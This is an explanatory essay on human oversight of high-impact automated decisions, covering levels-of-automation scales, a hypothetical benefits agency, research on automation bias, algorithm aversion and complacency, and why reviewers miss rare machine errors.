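# How much automation is appropriate for a task with serious consequences: human oversight of high-impact AI decisions

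## What lies between a manual decision and a fully automatic one?

Human oversight of automated decisions means involving people in decisions that a machine makes or helps to make, so that they can check, change or stop the result. Engineers first studied it in aircraft, power plants and remotely controlled vehicles, and it has since spread to offices and clinics. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes hospitals that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find bleeding in the brain and governments that use it to distribute benefits. It adds that regulators who worry about such systems often require or encourage human involvement somewhere in the process.

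Many of these systems fall between fully manual and fully automatic. A machine may gather the facts and leave the judgement to a person, propose an answer, or act and report afterwards. A system's level of automation is how much of the task the machine does and how much authority it has to act without a person.

The level of automation matters most for high-impact decisions, meaning those with serious effects on someone's safety, health, liberty, livelihood or legal rights. Examples include refusing parole and stopping a disability payment, but not recommending a film. Statutes define these decisions differently, but the basic test is what happens to the person if the decision is wrong. Adding a human to such a decision makes it safer only if the human can notice an error and has the time and authority to act on it.

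### The ten-level scale

The best-known description of the middle ground comes from underwater work. In the 1970s, divers were risking their lives at great depths, and no robot could yet do the job alone. As a compromise, engineers wanted a computer that could do a short task by itself, such as unscrewing a nut, and then return control to an operator on the surface. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and listed ten ways to divide the work between operator and computer.

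Their table ran to three pages, and later writers condensed it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, printed a short version in the 2003 edition of its human factors design standard. Numbered upwards from no help at all, the levels are these:

| Level | What the system does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
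| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Acts once the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | On the loop if someone asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the system judges it necessary | Barely on the loop |
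| 10 | Acts without any human involvement | Out of the loop |

A person is in the loop when nothing takes effect until that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself but the person watches and can stop or reverse it. People are out of the loop when nobody watches or takes part in the individual decision. The important break is between levels 5 and 6, because if the person doesn't respond, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

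"On the loop" covers very different jobs. At level 7, the machine tells its supervisor about every action. At level 8 it does so only when asked, and at level 9 it selects what to report. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Intermediate levels appealed to researchers partly as a way to avoid such jobs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several of these levels in a dynamic control task, on the idea that operators keep better track of the work when they still do part of it.

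Not everyone uses these terms this way. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in a particular decision as "in" the loop, even if that person cannot intervene effectively. Their definition includes most people whom others would place "on" the loop. They also point out that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. An elevator has no human in the loop if the task is moving the car up and down the shaft, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. Engineers sometimes use "out of the loop" for an operator who is present and formally in charge but has lost track of what is happening. The FAA standard applies the phrase to users distracted from the operation itself by the chore of adjusting the automation.

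Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add "human in command", in which a human has ultimate authority over a system and its objectives. They propose a human in the loop for high and medium risk and a human on the loop for low risk, but do not test whether this matching works. The categories also overlap in their examples. For "in command", they describe a researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects them, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop.

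### One agency at five levels

A hypothetical benefits agency that pays rent support to 200,000 people illustrates the differences. An AI system compares each claim with tax, bank and address records and estimates whether the claimant still qualifies. About 300 claims a day look doubtful. Six caseworkers handle them, so each has 50 files a day and roughly nine minutes per file. If the agency suspends a claim, payments stop during the investigation.

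At the first level, the system *ranks the files*, putting the most doubtful at the top of the pile, and the caseworkers investigate and decide for themselves. At the second, it *recommends* "suspend" or "continue" for each file, and the caseworker writes the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, becomes a concern here. At the third, the system *drafts the suspension letter for approval*. The caseworker can send it with one click but has to fill in a form to disagree. A human still makes every decision, as at the second level, but agreeing now takes much less effort than disagreeing.

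At the fourth level, the system *suspends unless stopped*. Each proposed suspension takes effect after five working days unless a caseworker objects. If flu keeps caseworkers away for a week, suspensions take effect without review, whereas at the previous level they would have waited in a backlog. At the fifth level, the system *suspends and notifies*. It stops the payment and tells the caseworker and the claimant at the same time. A caseworker can still reverse the suspension, but perhaps not before the claimant's rent is due.

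The last four arrangements sit at levels 4 to 7 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale. Ranking the files does not fit any level well, because the system offers no options and suggests no action but still determines which claimants get a caseworker's attention.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between them within one system.

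In the agency that ranks files, the first two stages are almost fully automatic. The computer pulls the records and turns them into a score. The caseworker still handles selection, and also implementation if she types the letter herself. Moving to *recommends* changes only the selection stage, while moving on to *suspends and notifies* hands both selection and implementation to the computer.

The division also shows a weakness that a single number hides. Suppose two agencies both use *drafts for approval*. In one, the caseworker sees the bank statement and the tax return, while in the other she sees only a summary written by the system, with a line reading "undeclared income: likely". Both agencies have a human in the loop at the selection stage. If the system has matched the claimant to a stranger's bank account, the first caseworker may notice the wrong name on the statement, but the second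 can't because the summary doesn't include it.

Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging designs first by their effects on human performance, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. The FAA standard has a blunter rule that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. At the benefits agency, this would rule out everything above *recommends*.

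### What the person is there to do

A level of automation defines what the machine may do but doesn't specify the person's role. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify it either, and they list nine possibilities. People may correct the system's output, serve as a backstop when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. They may also stand in as proof that somebody has done something about automation, slow the process down, preserve a job, or link the system to its users. One person often fills several of these roles, and some of them conflict.

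A human reviewer's most obvious job is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread. It then charged those who did not answer and began to take their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 percent of these determinations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is a poor measure of what the reviewers added, and 44 percent is still a very bad error rate for fraud accusations. To catch errors, a caseworker needs evidence from outside the system's own summary and enough time to read it.

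Supplying missing context can require more than studying the file, because the machine's output may be right for most people and wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse them. At the benefits agency, a claimant's balance may have jumped because she is holding the money for her brother's funeral. Every record is accurate, so the caseworker can't find the mistake by reading the file. The caseworker needs to telephone the claimant, and nine minutes per case is too little time to do that 50 times a day.

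Crootof and colleagues argue that a human can legitimately answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without these, the person becomes what M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result that others produced. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns from a technical perspective that arrangements with a human in the loop fail in different ways, often for reasons outside the human's control, and that laws that overlook this invite scapegoating. If the agency prints the caseworker's name on every letter, it should also let her refuse to sign without penalising her for falling behind.

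A claimant may want a hearing even when the decision is correct, so that she can tell her side to someone, learn the reasons and have a chance to change the outcome. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, whose study Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, although how the data had been gathered mattered far more. The person who gives the hearing doesn't need to be good at spotting faulty scores or to see all 300 files. An appeals officer who meets only the claimants who object would be enough, provided the officer can restore the payment and the meeting comes before the rent is due.

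If a faulty import doubles everyone's recorded income one night, the agency's doubtful claims might rise from 300 to 9,000. Each caseworker would see only 50 files, all of which look persuasive. The fault shows in the total, so the agency needs someone who watches totals instead of reading files. That person needs a switch that halts all suspensions and the authority to use it without first proving what went wrong.

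A single caseworker at the *drafts for approval* level does the first of these jobs passably and the other four badly. An agency that wants all five done will need more than one person, at different points in the process.

### Objections to a single scale

The ten-level scale puts human control at one end of a line and automation at the other, so more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a mistake and plots the two on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control, because there is no time for a person to intervene. Piano playing has high human control and low automation, while clocks and land mines are low on both. He argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both, as surgical robots already have. The machine does a great deal, and the surgeon makes finer cuts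 than she could by hand.

Part of this disagreement goes away once the stages are separate. The four-stage model can describe a surgical robot as highly automated in making a cut but hardly at all in selecting where to make it. Shneiderman dismisses that model too, because he thinks its underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair, since the model is meant for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. But he is right that the stages leave out how much control people have. Two agencies may both *suspend and notify*, the same level of automation, but give their caseworkers different amounts of control. One may provide a clear log and a button that restores the payment the same day, while the other requires a request to the software supplier.

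In a 2002 article that Crootof and colleagues rely on, Dekker and Woods object to the habit of dividing tasks according to what people and machines each do better. The FAA standard's rule to automate only the functions that machines perform well is an example. Dekker and Woods argue that automating part of a job turns the rest into a different job, with its own strengths and weaknesses. The caseworker who used to investigate claims now checks a machine's investigations, and people are poor at sustained checking.

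Reducing automation also does not necessarily give control back to people. Crootof and colleagues recount the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in August 2017, which killed ten sailors and led the Navy to charge the captain with homicide. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. The ship turned unexpectedly while the crew believed they could not steer.

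Shneiderman reports that Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of complex process control, write that human factors models of this kind were of little use in predicting how well people and automation would perform, though they base this on work they had not yet published.

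The scale is still useful for describing authority. Applied to one stage at a time, it separates a system that waits for a person from one that proceeds without her, and that difference deserves a precise name when decisions are high-impact. But the scale doesn't describe the person's working conditions. A claimant who knows that the agency *suspends unless stopped* can work out that her payment will end in five days if nobody objects, but she can't tell whether anybody will open her file in that time, because that depends on staffing.

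## How often do people follow a wrong recommendation?

People who have seen a machine's answer often fail to disagree with it when it is wrong, so a caseworker who opens a file may still follow a bad recommendation. This tendency, called automation bias, can persist even when other evidence contradicts the machine. It produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by suspending a claim because the system matched the claimant to a stranger's bank account. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when nobody checks a fraudulent claim that the system ranked low.

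Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues described the problem in the 1990s, using flight simulations. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, while others watched the instruments without one. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its instructions when the instruments, which were always right, showed something else. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

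### Counting the errors

The simplest test for commission errors is to plant wrong recommendations among right ones and count how many people accept them. That count overstates the machine's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. For example, a caseworker who can't read a tax return will miss undeclared income even without the computer's advice. The most direct way to find out what people would have answered unaided is to ask each person twice, before and after they see the recommendation. When someone changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, researchers call it a *negative consultation*.

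Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again after a two-week break with a working AI system. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the threshold for a type of DNA test. AI support improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI ended up on the wrong side along with it. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6 and 11 percent.

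The 7 percent figure is a share of all assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it understates how often experts abandon a correct judgment when the AI is wrong. Suppose a benefits system makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a caseworker would have judged 15 of those 20 cases correctly by herself. If she changes six of those 15 right answers to wrong ones, the rate of negative consultations is 6 percent, but she followed the wrong recommendation in 40 percent of the cases where it could have misled her.

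Chance can also inflate the measure. A pathologist who estimates 24 percent one week might say 27 percent two weeks later even without advice. If the AI's estimate is also on the wrong side of 25, the change counts as a negative consultation. A second round without the AI would show how often people change sides anyway.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice pulled it. The *weight of advice* compares the distance a person moved with the distance she could have moved:

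weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight people give to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards it, as a fraction of the gap. A pathologist who first says 20 percent, sees the AI's 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54 percent. The pathologists in their own study gave the AI nearly as much influence as their first estimates, and more when time was short. Splitting the difference with a good independent adviser is sensible, but giving bad advice the same weight as good advice is a fault.

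Omission errors are harder to study. The experimenter has to create a problem that the machine fails to flag, then compare people who have the machine with people who don't. An experiment that shows a recommendation in every case can't measure them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. But most available figures concern commission errors. This gap is serious for an agency that only ranks the files, because its most likely mistake is never opening one.

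### What wrong advice does to physicians

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions from a supposed AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. Sánchez notes that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* breaks down the results by experience:

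| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. However, these figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so the 37-point gap for the most experienced group combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

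A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI, so their unaided readings serve as the comparison. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without AI but only 23 percent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 percent. Very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent, although that figure is based on just 30 readings.

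Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training made a large difference. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77 percent of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45 percent when it was wrong. For malignant cases, where a wrong estimate could lead a doctor to send a woman with cancer home, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 91 to 89 percent.

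These two experiments suggest that expertise protects people better than one would conclude from the mammography figures. But the wrong risk estimates in the residents' cases differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the advanced residents had little confidence in them. Experienced residents would find it harder to catch a smaller error, such as an estimate of 20 percent when the true risk is 35 percent.

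Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for diagnoses. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided. Some also saw images highlighting the parts of an X-ray behind each prediction, but these explanations did little to help.

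The problem is different with chatbots because a physician can choose whether to consult one. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the participants consulted the chatbot.

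Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Those with access to sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those with access to flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians with flawed advice also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76 percent of cases compared with 91 percent.

The average understates the effect of each flawed recommendation. Only half of the cases contained an error, so if the others were unaffected, physicians lost about 23 points on each case that did. However, the control group received sound advice, which may have raised its score above what physicians would have achieved alone. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough to prevent the drop in scores.

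#### Learning from outcomes

Physicians often find out later whether a patient got better, which should eventually expose a faulty system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with two experiments involving 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

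In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56 percent of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the physicians gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

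In the second experiment, with another 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

Following the labels made it harder to discover that they were wrong. A physician who treats 78 percent of 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only six or seven untreated, which makes it hard to notice that people recover just as often without the drug. A caseworker who suspends almost every claim the system marks as doubtful has the same difficulty, because she rarely learns what would have happened if she had let one continue.

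Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have had good reason to defer, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. This defence works better for the decision to treat than for the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. AI may not have been essential to the result, because an earlier study by Vinas and others found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, using labels not explicitly attributed to an AI.

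### Crowd workers and cadets

In medical cases, it is hard to tell whether people failed to check or failed to understand. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a more mechanical task, asking 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables with a value "according to the AI", which the researchers had chosen themselves, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

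A reviewer's performance can be measured by the correction rate, which is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the spoiling rate, which is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. In this experiment, some participants only had to reject a wrong value, not correct it, so the nearest measure of the correction rate is how often participants noticed the error. They noticed 82 percent of misspelled values, such as those with two digits confused, about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to see.

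The missed errors should not all be attributed to automation bias. No group did the task without suggestions, and the results for one table suggest confusion instead. The AI's suggested value for that table was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of the participants judged the value correctly, whereas people who deferred blindly to the AI would have accepted it.

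Beck and colleagues also varied the effort of disagreeing. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one, while the rest only had to click. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer values, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared in a model with more controls. Suppose the agency that *drafts the suspension letter for approval* demands a form from any caseworker who disagrees. If the form discourages both justified and unjustified objections, the agency could be just as accurate overall but make more wrongful suspensions and fewer overpayments, and losing the rent money usually does more harm than an overpayment.

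Two other features of the experiment made no consistent difference: a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, and whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Among participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those with more favourable views of AI missed more of its errors. But the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment followed the labels regardless of their attitudes to AI, so a questionnaire may not be a reliable way to pick reviewers.

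In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had seconds to answer, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

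When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these understate how often people switched when the AI was wrong, because the total includes rounds where its advice was right.

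The cadets' training may explain their advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment did not test the effect of training. The cadets had also scored 77 percent in practice rounds, while the public had scored 52 percent, which is close to guessing because each aircraft had only two possible identities. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for practice scores. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people gained experience with chatbots in that time.

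Cadets changed their answers about as often with AI advice (6.5 percent of rounds) as with advice from a human analyst (6.1 percent), so some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to an adviser. The adviser's testing made more difference to them. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way.

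### Refusing good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement even when the algorithm is more reliable. This is called algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and others, which found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperformed humans overall. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

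In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 percent of 833 respondents agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm. Only 8.4 percent agreed that the algorithm's should. Students who hold the majority view still might not judge independently when a suggestion appears beside a particular mammogram.

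It is hard to say how common algorithm aversion is. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44 percent of cadets' trials and 45 percent of the public's, far more often than automation bias, but they seem to have overcounted. Their figure for cadets rests on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore appears to include rounds in which the advice correctly agreed with the cadet's first answer, so keeping that answer did not mean rejecting the advice.

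Whether sceptical reviewers make fewer mistakes than trusting ones depends on how often the machine is wrong. Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI were more accurate, but more than half of the suggestions they scored contained errors. Suppose a trusting caseworker at the benefits agency catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 5 percent of right ones, while a sceptical caseworker catches 80 percent and wrongly changes 15 percent. If 60 of 100 recommendations are wrong, the trusting caseworker makes 26 wrong decisions and the sceptic makes 18. If only five are wrong and their habits stay the same, the trusting caseworker makes about seven wrong decisions and the sceptic about 15.

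Reviewers can also follow a machine's advice when it fits their prejudices and question it when it doesn't, which is called selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands in research published in 2023. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with civil servants, and suggested that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert to it.

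Average error rates can hide unequal treatment by human reviewers. Suppose that caseworkers catch 70 percent of wrongful suspensions overall, but 85 percent for claimants with familiar surnames and 55 percent for an equally large group with foreign ones. The overall rate would look respectable even though human review was adding to the discrimination it was supposed to catch. To detect this, a researcher has to vary the claimant's identity while keeping the rest of the file the same.

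### Would people do better at work?

Sánchez classes the evidence that reliance on AI harms physicians' performance as a "signal", meaning that it rests on single studies or on designs with important limits. The experiments show that people follow wrong advice they could have rejected, but not how often this happens in a clinic or a benefits office. Some of the experiments' flaws would make the rate look too high, and others would make it look too low.

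Experiments usually plant errors far more often than real systems make them. Wrong suggestions made up 30 percent of the total in the mammography experiment and half in the flawed arm of the chatbot trial. Frequent errors give people repeated chances to become suspicious, so these experiments probably understate how readily people accept an occasional wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A caseworker who handles 50 files a day with a system that errs in 2 percent of them sees about one wrong recommendation a day, and has little to remind her to look for it. The experiments also overstate the total harm, because a system that errs less often gives people fewer mistakes to follow, even if they accept a larger share of them.

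Researchers who simulate an AI system can control its errors, but those errors may not be realistic. Crude mistakes, like risk estimates that are 40 points off, are easier to catch than the plausible mistakes of a good system, so experiments that use crude mistakes probably understate how often people follow wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this by using a working AI and its own errors. However, its predictions were highly accurate on only about half of the images, so the pathologists had more chances to be misled than they would with a system fit for routine use.

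Most experiments probably exaggerate automation bias because they give participants so little information. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study had no patient histories, and the residents read descriptions instead of looking at scans. At work, a physician can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and she may already know where the system tends to fail. People with fewer of these resources follow the AI more often, and it is more reasonable for them to do so. The exaggeration is probably smaller for a caseworker who has nine minutes and sees only the system's summary.

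Participants' mistakes in these experiments could not hurt anyone. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians' responses to advice, acknowledges that a web-based test can only partly capture the risk of a real decision. Fear of harming someone probably makes people check more carefully, so the lack of consequences should inflate the error rates. The failed bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence against this, since it offered only 75 pence to the top tenth of participants. But participants also know that somebody will mark their answers, which may make them more careful than a caseworker who is approving her fortieth letter of the day and may never hear about the ones she got wrong.

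## Does supervision weaken as automation improves?

A reviewer who checks a poor system gets plenty of practice at finding its mistakes. As the system improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so she gets less practice and may become worse at finding those that remain. The classic version of this argument is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial process control with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

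Bainbridge describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks depend on knowledge that operators used to gain by running the plant themselves.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like a novice, even though takeovers happen when something has gone wrong and require more skill than usual. She also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process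 was doing, but someone who has to step into an emergency has no time to do this.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

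Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training. She also warns that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that later supervisors would not have this experience. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who investigated claims for ten years may sense that a bank account belongs to someone else, while a colleague who joined after the system arrived may have read only its summaries.

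The paper is mostly argument, with few measurements of its own. It also combines problems of attention, rarity and lost skill, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested for it with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software watched the gauges and fixed malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were catching substantially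 fewer of the missed malfunctions than the others were.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind in more detail, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the software caught 14 at its high setting and nine at its low one. After the fourth block, participants whose software alternated between the settings were catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose software stayed at one setting. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-setting group then improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

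This experiment does not show that better software makes people less watchful. Among participants whose software had constant reliability, those whose software missed seven malfunctions per block did no better than those whose software missed two. The experiment had so few participants that the researchers could have overlooked a moderate difference, but the evidence suggests that constant reliability is the problem. The researchers suggest that complacency would also limit performance with software that works more than 99 percent of the time, although they did not test this. This is plausible, because software that makes one mistake in 1,000 cases will seem constantly reliable to its users.

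Supervision also seems to weaken only when people have other work to do. When participants in the 1993 study had nothing to do but watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. In the 1992 experiment, participants looked away from the gauges partly because the researchers had told them to focus on tracking and fuel. Doing so may have been sensible, since the software caught most malfunctions at its high setting and nobody else was managing the fuel. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency, which means checking less than one should.

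*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. In a 2026 policy essay, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola describes his own research on AI assistance. Systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them then missed even obvious errors. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

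### Rare errors

People also miss rare things when no machine is helping them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Someone who almost never finds a target tends to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

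Reading a benefits file is different from scanning a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. But errors in a good system can be much rarer than one in 100. At 50 files a day, a caseworker who works 220 days a year reviews 11,000 files. If each takes nine minutes, her year looks like this:

| Share of the system's outputs that are wrong | Errors she meets in a year | Files per error | Reading time per error |
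|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 10 | 1.5 hours |
| 1% | 110 | 100 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 11 | 1,000 | 150 hours |

She meets five errors a day with the worst of these systems and about one a month with the best. Suppose she catches 80 percent of the errors from the worst system but only 40 percent of those from the best. Her supervision is much weaker with the best system, but the number of errors she misses falls from 220 a year to about seven. If all errors are equally serious, claimants are far better off with the good system and the inattentive reviewer.

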